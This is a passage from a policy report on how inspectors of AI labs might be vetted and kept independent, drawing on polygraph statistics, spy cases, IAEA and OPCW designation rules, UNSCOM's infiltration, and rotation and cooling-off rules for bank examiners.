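Some American agencies add a polygraph, or lie detector, to the background investigation. One is the National Security Agency, whose director sets the standard for the classified test of AI models. The machine records heart rate and other physical reactions while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying, but frightened people can have the same reactions as liars.

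The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what would happen if the government gave polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumes a more accurate test than the research gave reason to expect, and it gives results for two settings, one meant to catch most spies and the other to pass most loyal staff. The last two rows of the table follow from its figures.

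| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,250 |

At the sensitive setting, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly fails only 16 per cent of everyone else. But there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so the 16 per cent swamps the 80. The general formula is:

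share of flagged people who are spies = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one in 1,000 people in a group is a spy, and a test catches 80% of spies but also wrongly flags 16% of innocent people. About one in 200 of the people it flags would be a spy.

At the strict setting, nearly all innocent employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. Passing is almost worthless as evidence of loyalty, since it only lowers an employee's chance of being a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250.

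An AI inspectorate has far fewer staff than a nuclear laboratory, and foreign intelligence services may try harder to infiltrate it. If it employed 200 people and two were spies, ten times the rate in the committee's example, the sensitive test would flag about 32 innocent employees and one or two spies. Roughly 20 of every 21 people flagged would be innocent. Few inspectorates could investigate a sixth of their staff, let alone operate without them.

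The same arithmetic applies to any warning sign that many honest people share, such as debt, a divorce or a relative in China. Nobody has good figures for how accurately a full background investigation separates spies from other people, so we can't do the calculation for one. But an investigation has an advantage over the polygraph because it can find a fact that settles the matter, such as an undeclared payment.

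The polygraph also has uses that don't depend on its accuracy. People who believe in it may confess or decide not to apply, and the National Research Council thought it likely to have some value for this reason. Its committee advised treating a failed test at most as a trigger for further investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. It also warned that faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

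### When do spies turn?

An honest and thorough entrance check would have passed Ames, John Walker and Robert Hanssen, because none of them had started spying when they joined. Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began spying in 1985. Walker had been in the US Navy for more than a decade when he walked into the Soviet embassy in 1967. Hanssen began spying about three years after he joined the FBI. Ana Montes, the well-known exception, had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she lasted 16 years there.

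Since 1987, the US Defense Department has kept a database of Americans who spied. It held 173 people when Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) was published, and Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) extended the series to 2015. Few of them took a job in order to spy. Most offered themselves to a foreign government after gaining access, and foreign recruiters approached the rest.

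Money was the main motive for American spies in the 1980s, often mixed with resentment at work or a wish for excitement. Secrecy News reported that the 2008 study found more spies with foreign ties and divided loyalties since the end of the Cold War, although 65 per cent were still native born.

These histories support checks during service, since debts, grudges and new allegiances mostly appear after the entrance check. But the database covers only spies who were caught, and it draws largely on public sources. It omits people whom the entrance check deterred, so it makes that check look less useful than it is.

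False alarms accumulate when checks are repeated. If a yearly review wrongly flags a random 1 per cent of loyal staff each time, almost 10 per cent of them will be wrongly flagged at least once in ten years. Such a review is tolerable only if a false alarm does little harm to the person flagged.

### Watching people without accusing them

The US Department of Energy monitors people who work with nuclear weapons and bomb-grade material through its Human Reliability Program. Members must already hold the department's highest clearance. Every year a supervisor reviews their conduct, medical staff assess their physical and mental health, and a security official reviews their file. They take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. They must also report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues.

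A supervisor who has doubts about someone can take them off sensitive work immediately. Under the programme's rules, this is a precaution and not a finding that the person is unfit, and it isn't in itself a reason to cut their pay. The worker can contest a decision to make the removal permanent. These protections matter for security as well as fairness, because employees who expect to lose their careers over a drinking problem will hide it, and their friends will hide it too.

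The approach assumes that people notice things computers don't. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review that draws on 35 years of research, similarly argues for using social science rather than relying on technical defences alone. An AI inspectorate could adopt the yearly conversation and the protected time off sensitive work without the urine tests. Short postings make unusual behaviour harder to notice, because a lab that hosts an evaluator for six weeks doesn't know how that person normally behaves. The evaluator's own employer has to watch for it instead.

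Employers often notice warning signs and do nothing. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) drew ten lessons from past failures at nuclear sites and elsewhere. They warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem, that anyone will read the red flags properly, or that staff follow the security rules. They also note that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They suspect insiders in the remaining cases too, because nobody realised the material was missing. That inference is reasonable but can't be checked.

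A more recent American case fits their warning about red flags. Jack Teixeira, a young airman with a top-secret clearance, posted hundreds of pages of military intelligence to an online chat group. His superiors had caught him taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and told him to stop. They recorded further concerns in October and early 2023, but he kept his access until the FBI arrested him that April.

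Even perfect vetting and attentive colleagues can't rule out coercion, because it can work on people whatever their records. In December 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland took the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage, forced the men to help empty the vault in Belfast, and got away with £26.5 million.

### Two engineers at AI labs

The men in the two best-documented recent insider cases at AI companies had the sort of access that embedded evaluators are now getting, though neither was an inspector.

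Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the original indictment, he began copying files in May 2022. In June a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from that October, meeting investors, and later founded his own company. To get past Google's leak-detection software, he pasted material into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

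In August 2026 the judge threw out all seven of Ding's convictions for economic espionage, finding too little evidence that he intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding was sentenced to 11 months and 29 days, as Rosen reports in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), and he is appealing.

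A check on the Google employee in 2019 would have come three years too early. Checks during his employment could have found much more, including a second job and a long stay abroad, both of which clearance holders in the United States must report. Google could also have compared his badge records with his travel.

The OpenAI case is unproven. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. They also say his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting conversations, and jury selection begins on 20 January.

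His history looks unremarkable for a Silicon Valley engineer. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and become a permanent resident in 2020, as Ortutay and Marcelo report in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). His citizenship interview was weeks away. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture. An investigator might well have asked about that, but many engineers get job offers from the Gulf, and accepting one is legal.

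The judge released him on bail in November, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). If the allegations are true, OpenAI's physical security did more than any background check could have. Staff found the device within about two days, and cameras had filmed him near a room he was not authorized to enter. He had also used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

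### What vetting costs

Vetting casts suspicion on some groups more than others. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph much as liars do. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, passed a polygraph in December 1998, but the FBI later interpreted the same charts differently. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 charges, and the judge apologised to him.

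Excluding people by origin would also be poor security. Suppose a workforce of 10,000 includes 1,000 naturalised citizens and ten spies, and that naturalised citizens account for 35 per cent of the spies, the share that the 2008 study implies. Barring all naturalised citizens would keep out three or four spies and about 996 loyal people, and leave six or seven spies in place. Nowrasteh (2021) argues in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* that the benefits of measures against espionage should exceed their costs, and a blanket ban is unlikely to pass that test. Exclusion can also help a rival country. The United States took away the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's clearance in 1950 and five years later let him leave for China, where he built up the country's missile programme.

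Defenders of vetting can reply that the better systems consider an applicant's particular ties and honesty about them, rather than birthplace. A brother in a foreign ministry is relevant whatever the applicant's background. American applicants also have a right to written reasons for a refusal and to an appeal. Staff at private evaluators have these rights only if a contract provides them, so a lab that rejects an evaluator on security grounds may never have to explain the decision.

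For AI, the most serious drawback of vetting is probably that it worsens the shortage of experts. In 2022, according to the think tank MacroPolo, more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Allowing only citizens to inspect would exclude many of the people best able to do it. Delay would exclude others, because an investigation for a top-secret clearance can take eight months, while Transluce's posting at OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo Research's lasts four months.

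An inspectorate can avoid much of the delay by vetting a pool of people before any lab needs them, and by reserving the full investigation for those who will handle weights or classified tests. Someone who only reads a model's answers on a lab's own laptop can do less damage, so a lighter check that takes a few weeks may be enough.

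## How do international bodies choose inspectors whom rival states accept?

International inspectorates mostly let the states they inspect judge applicants' loyalty. They check an applicant's qualifications and references, then send the name to each state, which can refuse it. This procedure, called designation, lets a state keep out people it suspects of spying, but it also lets the state get rid of inspectors who are good at their jobs.

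Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, UN staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states promise not to try to influence them. Similar rules bind staff at the IAEA and the OPCW. But international inspectorates can't vet people as governments do, because governments hold the police, tax and intelligence files that might reveal a hidden debt or a foreign paymaster. If an inspectorate asks a government whether one of its citizens is trustworthy, that government can block people it dislikes and recommend its own agents.

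### The American loyalty board

The United States spent three decades vetting its citizens for international bodies. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee was looking for communists among the Americans at UN headquarters in New York. Trygve Lie, the Secretary-General, dismissed American staff who invoked their constitutional right not to answer its questions. In January 1953 President Truman issued Executive Order 10422, which required a loyalty check on Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to. President Eisenhower added a loyalty board that June.

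Officials first searched government files. If they found anything "derogatory", the FBI carried out a full field investigation, according to the text of the order published by the National Archives. The board then gave an opinion on whether there was reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the American government. The Secretary of State passed this opinion to the employer, formally only as advice.

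In 1953 the UN's staff tribunal ruled for 11 of 21 dismissed Americans. The United States wanted the General Assembly to refuse to pay their compensation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the Assembly had no right to refuse. The American director-general of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, declined to renew the contracts of staff who would not cooperate with the loyalty board. The tribunal that heard their cases ruled for them in 1955, reasoning that the head of an international body must not carry out one member state's loyalty policy.

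These rulings protected people who already had jobs. Applicants still needed clearance until two of them went to court in the United States. One was David Ozonoff, a public health doctor who had been investigated for months in 1970 before the World Health Organization (WHO) hired him to write a monograph, and who did not want to go through it again. Judge Breyer (1984), in *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, noted that the WHO had a screening agreement with the United States and apparently with no other country. The appeals court ruled that the order violated free speech, because an applicant who wanted the job would avoid political views that might count as disloyal.

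The second case, brought by William Hinton, ended the programme. Hinton wrote books on China and advised a UN grassland project in Inner Mongolia. He received clearance in 1980, 1981 and 1982, but his 1983 application took about twenty months, and nobody explained why. Without clearance he got no UN contract that year, so he worked on the same project as an employee of the Chinese government.

Judge Troutman (1986), in *Hinton v. Devine*, found that no part of the order was enforceable. The order did not define "loyalty" or "derogatory information", let officials send damaging material to the employer before the applicant could answer it, and covered every post, however harmless. The court forbade the government to advise any international organisation on the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen", according to the law journal note *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees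 Declared Unconstitutional*.

The case for vetting is stronger for an inspector with access to weapons secrets than for a grassland adviser, and Troutman did not decide whether a president could ever set standards for such jobs. A check limited to sensitive posts, with defined grounds and a right of reply, would meet most of his objections. Other states would still object to one government screening supposedly independent staff. The Soviet Union had more control over its citizens at the UN because it lent nearly all of them for fixed terms, so their careers depended on Moscow.

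### What the IAEA and the OPCW can check

Both organisations must recruit for competence and integrity while drawing staff from many countries. Their vacancy notices mostly list degrees, years of technical experience, languages and fitness to work in protective equipment. They can check diplomas, call former employers and ask about convictions.

International bodies have no power to search a national police database, examine a spouse's bank account or question neighbours. They can ask an applicant for a police certificate, but a government that has planted a spy will certify that the spy has a clean record. These bodies would probably have no way to detect an intelligence service's payments to an applicant.

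The OPCW relies partly on controls after recruitment. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and their appraisals must consider how well they protect confidential information. Most leave within seven years. A state also gets 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee receives clearance to see confidential information about it. The IAEA's inspectors need the approval of its 35-state Board of Governors before the agency proposes them to any country.

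### How designation works

The IAEA has let states refuse individual inspectors almost from the start. Its rules of the early 1960s gave a state 30 days to reply when the agency proposed an inspector, and allowed the state to object later. Today the procedure depends on the agreement. Most states with nuclear activities have a safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Many also have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The table compares the IAEA's model texts for these two agreements, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, with the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

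| | Safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state receives | Name, qualifications, nationality, grade | Notice that the Board has approved the inspector | Name, nationality, rank, qualifications, experience |
| Time to answer | 30 days | 3 months | 30 days |
| If the state doesn't answer | No designation | The inspector is designated | The inspector is designated |
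| Can it object later? | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time | Yes, with effect after 30 days |

Under the first system, a state can keep an inspector out by doing nothing, but under the other two it has to refuse explicitly, which makes obstruction more visible.

The chemical weapons rules also bar a state from having anyone removed from an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection. Otherwise it could wait to see who was coming and reject the inspector most likely to find something. The state must accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them.

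A state can refuse an OPCW inspector without giving a reason. This is sensible if its evidence against the inspector comes from a secret source, but it also means that nobody can tell a real suspicion from a pretext. The remedy is political. The OPCW's Director-General can take refusals that hamper its work to the Executive Council. Under the IAEA model agreement, the agency proposes someone else, and repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board "with a view to appropriate action", which the agreement doesn't specify.

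### Iran's refusals

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, so it has the stronger veto over inspectors. On 28 October 2019 an alarm went off as an inspector entered the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran's ambassador said the detector had repeatedly picked up explosive nitrates on her and nobody else, according to AP's *IAEA disputes Iran claim that inspector tested positive for explosives* (2019). He said that she went to the bathroom while the guards waited for a woman to search her, and that she tested negative afterwards. Iran cancelled her accreditation.

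The IAEA did not accept Iran's account, but gave no details. Saboteurs had attacked Iranian nuclear sites before, so Iran had reason to take an alarm seriously. But nitrates are also common in fertiliser, so the alarm could have been false. Outsiders can't tell whether Iran excluded a dangerous visitor, reacted to a false alarm or invented a pretext, and the designation rules did not require Iran to prove anything.

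The refusals of September 2023 did more damage. Iran removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, according to *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

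A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) said that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the IAEA's inspection team, which already had no Americans or Britons. Iran's foreign ministry presented the decision as retaliation for "political abuses" by the governments of those four countries, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

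An inspection in January 2023 shows why experience matters. Inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant, and found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a way substantially different from what it had declared. A less experienced inspector might have missed the change. *Iran says UN watchdog inspector made centrifuge report error*, in L'Orient Today, quotes an Iranian spokesman as saying that an inspector had made a mistake and had since realised it. The agency still reported the change to its members.

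The agency could appoint new inspectors faster than it could replace the expertise of those Iran had barred. Grossi was still calling the removals a "very serious blow" in November, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Board took no action against Iran at its meeting that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

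### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

States have good reason to fear spies among inspectors. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM needed weapons experts immediately and had little money, so governments lent it staff and often kept paying their salaries. Some came from military or intelligence services, and Iraq, having just lost the war, had no right to refuse anyone.

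UNSCOM also needed secret intelligence, because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents and moving them ahead of inspections. The United States flew a U-2 spy plane for UNSCOM, and several countries passed on tips. From 1996 inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units that guarded and moved the hidden material. Scott Ritter, an American inspector and former Marine intelligence officer, helped run this work, and Israel helped interpret the recordings.

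UNSCOM's leaders had approved the eavesdropping to find weapons. But in 1998 the United States took it over, using automatic equipment that sent the intercepted signals to its own analysts. Ritter, who resigned that August, later complained that the United States shared only part of what it learned. Iraqi military communications were useful both for finding hidden weapons and for choosing bombing targets.

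UNSCOM did not know about a second operation. Cameras the commission had installed at Iraqi sites sent pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians working on this system were intelligence personnel and had hidden antennas in it. For almost three years the antennas had picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to the cameras.

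Iraq had long accused the Americans on the UNSCOM teams of spying, and expelled them in November 1997. The accusation was partly true, although Iraq had also lied for years about its weapons programmes. The inspectors left in December 1998, before newspapers reported the spying and just before four days of American and British bombing. Iraq never let UNSCOM return. Rolf Ekéus, who led the commission until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had also wanted information on Saddam Hussein's movements.

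An American background check would not have exposed the technicians, because they were doing what their government wanted. UNSCOM needed to know whom its staff worked for, but it had let governments keep employing those staff.

The Security Council changed how weapons inspectors for Iraq were employed in December 1999, when it replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Resolution 1284 required the new staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, drawn from as many countries as possible. The UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments through a small office but refused to give them information in return.

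Independence from governments deprived UNMOVIC of some expertise, and former UNSCOM inspectors complained that the recruits were inexperienced. It also did nothing to improve background checks. In November 2002 The Washington Post reported that UNMOVIC had recruited an American munitions expert who was prominent in sadomasochist clubs, and UNMOVIC admitted that it had not investigated his background. The State Department had recommended him. He offered to resign, but Blix kept him. He had not hidden his private life, so it would have been hard to blackmail him over it, but UNMOVIC had evidently not checked for anything more serious.

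UNMOVIC inspected 411 sites in the months before the invasion of March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. American teams searching after the invasion found none either. No infiltration of UNMOVIC on the scale of UNSCOM's seems to have come to light, but UNMOVIC was in Iraq for less than four months, which gave a spy much less time than the relay operation had.

### Iran's accusations in 2025

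Replacing individual inspectors won't help if a state has lost confidence in the whole inspectorate. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board censured Iran for not answering questions about old traces of uranium. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran suspended cooperation and expelled the inspectors on 4 July, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA*. One of its grievances was that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks.

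Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of Iran's parliament, went further, alleging that guards had repeatedly found microchips in inspectors' shoes and declaring that the inspectors were spies, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). Iran also said it would bar Grossi, whom it accused of spying and of legitimising the bombing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran escalates standoff with UN nuclear watchdog*.

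Iran does not appear to have let outsiders examine the chips. Grossi denied that the IAEA had given anyone grounds for war. He told CNN a few days into the bombing that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he had said this too late.

The dispute continued in November 2026, when Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring was blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The evidence that the inspectors spied is weak, but Iran can still worry that their findings will help someone choose targets, and it can cite UNSCOM as a precedent.

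### Immunity

A state that believes an inspector is a spy usually can't put that person on trial. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have much the same protection as diplomats while they are in the country, so its authorities may not arrest them or search their papers. After they leave, they are still protected for what they did as part of their work.

Immunity partly protects inspectors from coercion, because without it a state could threaten to jail an inspector who was about to report something awkward. This protection can fail. In the 2019 case, Iran temporarily stopped the inspector from leaving the country, which the IAEA called unacceptable, according to Space Daily's *Iran's treatment of nuclear inspector not acceptable*. According to the International Crisis Group, Iran's ambassador denied that anyone had detained her, and said that Iran had security concerns and did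 not intend to violate inspectors' immunity.

The drawback of immunity is that a guilty inspector may go home without facing trial. The OPCW's Director-General can waive immunity if it would obstruct justice and if waiving it would not harm the convention's work. The waiver must be explicit. Under the convention, a serious leak of confidential information can be a reason for a waiver, but the OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff. If an inspector sold a chemical company's secrets, the company would therefore need the OPCW, the inspector's own employer, to waive immunity before a court could hear the case.

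Private AI evaluators such as METR's staff have no such immunity. A lab can sue them for breaking a contract and police can arrest them, which makes them easier to punish for theft but also easier to intimidate.

### Who would inspect AI under a treaty?

Published proposals for international checks on AI cover what to inspect in much more detail than whom to send. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods, including visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. These visits would need inspectors whom rival governments trust near their most valuable technology.

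*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies countries instead of companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Each country's regulator would inspect that country's labs, which would avoid most visits by foreign inspectors. Governments could then vet inspectors using their own files, and no foreigner would need to see model weights. But the scheme assumes that a national regulator will report its own country's violations, which is hard to believe if the government thinks it is in a race.

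If the United States and China admitted foreign inspectors, each would probably refuse the other's citizens, and IAEA-style rules would allow it to. The inspectorate would have to recruit elsewhere, although few people outside those two countries have trained a frontier model. It could widen the pool by training its own inspectors years in advance. It would also benefit from copying the chemical weapons rules, under which a state accepts an inspector unless it objects, and nobody can remove an inspector once an inspection is announced.

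Some researchers hope that hardware can do much of the inspectors' work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips keep records of the models they train, so that inspectors could check what a developer has done by examining a sample of chips. Inspectors might then not need to see the lab's other secrets. But the people who design, install and repair the equipment could still spy, as those who looked after the relays in Iraq did.

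## Do rotation and cooling-off periods keep inspectors independent?

Rotation and cooling-off periods probably help a little. Rotation moves inspectors to a different site or ends their service after a fixed time, so that they don't grow too close to the people they check. Cooling-off periods temporarily bar former inspectors from working for a body they inspected, to discourage favours for a future employer. Some studies find that newcomers report more problems and that inspectors are more lenient when they hope for a job. Others find neither effect, and nobody has shown that five years at a site is better than three or ten. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates have loosened their limits because they struggle to replace the experts they lose.

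### How capture sets in

Inspectors can gradually come to share the outlook of the people they inspect, even without seeking personal gain. A bank examiner relies on the bank's staff to find documents and explain trades, and still needs their help after a disagreement. Examiners also hear the bank's reasons for its decisions every day, but seldom hear from the taxpayers who might have to rescue it.

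In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, most of them at the New York Fed. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) describes staff who feared contradicting their superiors, softened their findings to reach consensus and deferred to the banks. One supervisor told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

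Interviews held after a disaster can't establish what caused it, and Beim had no bolder inspectorate to compare with the New York Fed. But if he was right that examiners feared their superiors, rotation would not have removed that fear, because an examiner reassigned to another bank keeps the same bosses. Carmen Segarra's secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, convinced many critics that the culture had persisted after the report.

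### How long may an inspector stay?

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, keeps examiners inside the largest ones. After it missed problems such as JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" trading losses, it asked regulators from abroad to review its work. Jonathan Fiechter, the former OCC and IMF official who led the review, wanted long-serving examiners to move out of the banks and into shared offices, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. The reviewers feared that resident examiners might grow too close to a bank's managers or fail to notice a problem common to several banks. They also suggested that specialists work on several banks for shorter periods, which would ease the OCC's staff shortages (OCC, 2013). The OCC chose a five-year rotation schedule in May 2014, according to Federal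 Financial Analytics' *OCC to Rotate On-Site Examiners at Biggest U.S. Banks*.

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks through teams, each with a coordinator. A letter from the ECB (2017) says that coordinators must as a rule change banks every three to five years, to prevent "overly close relationships". The ECB was also phasing out coordinators who came from the same country as their bank. The ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams* says that other team members rotate too, but gives no interval.

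| Inspectorate | Who has to move | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | Examiners inside the largest banks | 5 years at one bank |
| Federal Reserve | Senior examiners of large banks | About 5 years at one bank |
| ECB | Team coordinators | 3 to 5 years at one bank |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Resident inspectors at power plants | 10 years at one site |
| IAEA | Professional staff without long-term contracts | 5 years' service, exceptionally 7 |
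| OPCW | Most professional staff | 7 years' service, with exceptions |

The bank and power plant rules move inspectors to other work, while the IAEA and the OPCW make them leave altogether.

Rotation works only if somebody also watches for conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in a review of large-bank supervision that weaknesses at the Federal Reserve could limit the Fed's use of ethics policies to prevent regulatory capture. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* gave the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) nine recommendations, including better records of how examiners reach decisions and checks for conflicts of interest. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three.

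### The year before an examiner may join the bank

Congress created the American cooling-off rule in 2004, after a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. The OCC's chief examiner at Riggs had gone to work for the bank in 2002. Senate investigators later reported that, while still at the OCC, he had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering.

Under section 10(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a senior examiner who had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two months of their final year may not take paid work there for one year after leaving. Violators can be fined up to $250,000 and banned from the industry for up to five years. The Federal Reserve's *SR 21-13 / CA 21-10* (2021) applies the rule to its examiners who have a continuing role, broad responsibility for the bank's ratings and the authority of a lead examiner. In November 2016 the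 Federal Reserve had extended the restriction to more people, including the deputies of the main examiners, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Extends Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2016).

The cooling-off rule applies to jobs at the bank an examiner inspected, but not to jobs at that bank's advisers or rivals. So it did not stop Rohit Bansal from joining Goldman Sachs, whose clients included the bank he used to examine.

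A one-year cooling-off period might have done more in the KPMG affair, because the inspection list that Brian Sweet took to KPMG would have been worthless twelve months later, although the selection criteria might still have been useful. But it would not have stopped Jeffrey Wada, who was still working for the regulator when he leaked information.

### Loans and shares

An inspector can also have a financial stake in the inspected company without working for it. American criminal law forbids bank examiners to borrow from a bank they examine, except through credit cards and home mortgages on ordinary terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a yearly list of companies whose shares and bonds its staff generally may not own. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated 11 employees who had reported themselves for holding such securities. In the cases it had completed,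 it found no evidence that they had done substantial work on matters involving those companies or profited much. The commission made them sell the securities. Because the investigation relied on self-reports, it gives little indication of how many other employees held prohibited securities without reporting them.

Germany tightened its rules after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. Staff at BaFin, the German financial regulator, had traded in Wirecard shares and related products in the months before. That October, BaFin barred its employees from trading in the securities of companies it supervises, and a 2021 law also restricted their trading. In January 2021, BaFin reported an employee to prosecutors on suspicion of insider trading in Wirecard. Such bans have a smaller downside than rotation, because an inspector who sells shares loses no expertise.

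### Does the hope of a job make inspectors lenient?

Economists have two opposing theories of how the prospect of a job at a bank affects its examiners. Under the "quid pro quo" theory, an examiner goes easy on a bank, hoping it will hire her. Under the "schooling" theory, banks want people who understand the rules and can spot problems, so an examiner gets hired by being good at her job, which may mean being strict. Cooling-off periods make sense under the first theory, but under the second they reduce the reward for doing the work well and may drive away the best applicants.

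Under American banking law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. This is close to an experiment because the calendar decides whose turn it is, and neither the bank nor the supervisor can choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings that each side gave the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading them more often. Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors.

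This is strong evidence that the choice of inspectorate affects the verdict. It is much weaker evidence about rotating individuals, because the two supervisors work for different bodies with different incentives. Agarwal and colleagues also looked for signs that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking, and found none. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. Leniency out of concern for the local economy is a form of capture that a cooling-off period would not prevent. Bank failures were also more common where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, though other differences between states could explain part of that.

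*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by three of the same economists, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, used a large collection of published CVs to follow people moving between banks and their regulators. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense. That fits the schooling theory better than the theory that regulators get bank jobs by being lenient, which predicts more departures when enforcement is weak. But banks in trouble with regulators also need to hire people who know the rules, whatever those people did as regulators. The study counts moves at the level of whole states, so it could easily miss an examiner doing a bank a favour.

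Studies that follow individuals are less reassuring. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated, comparing their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of the other companies they covered. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other likely employers. Those patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

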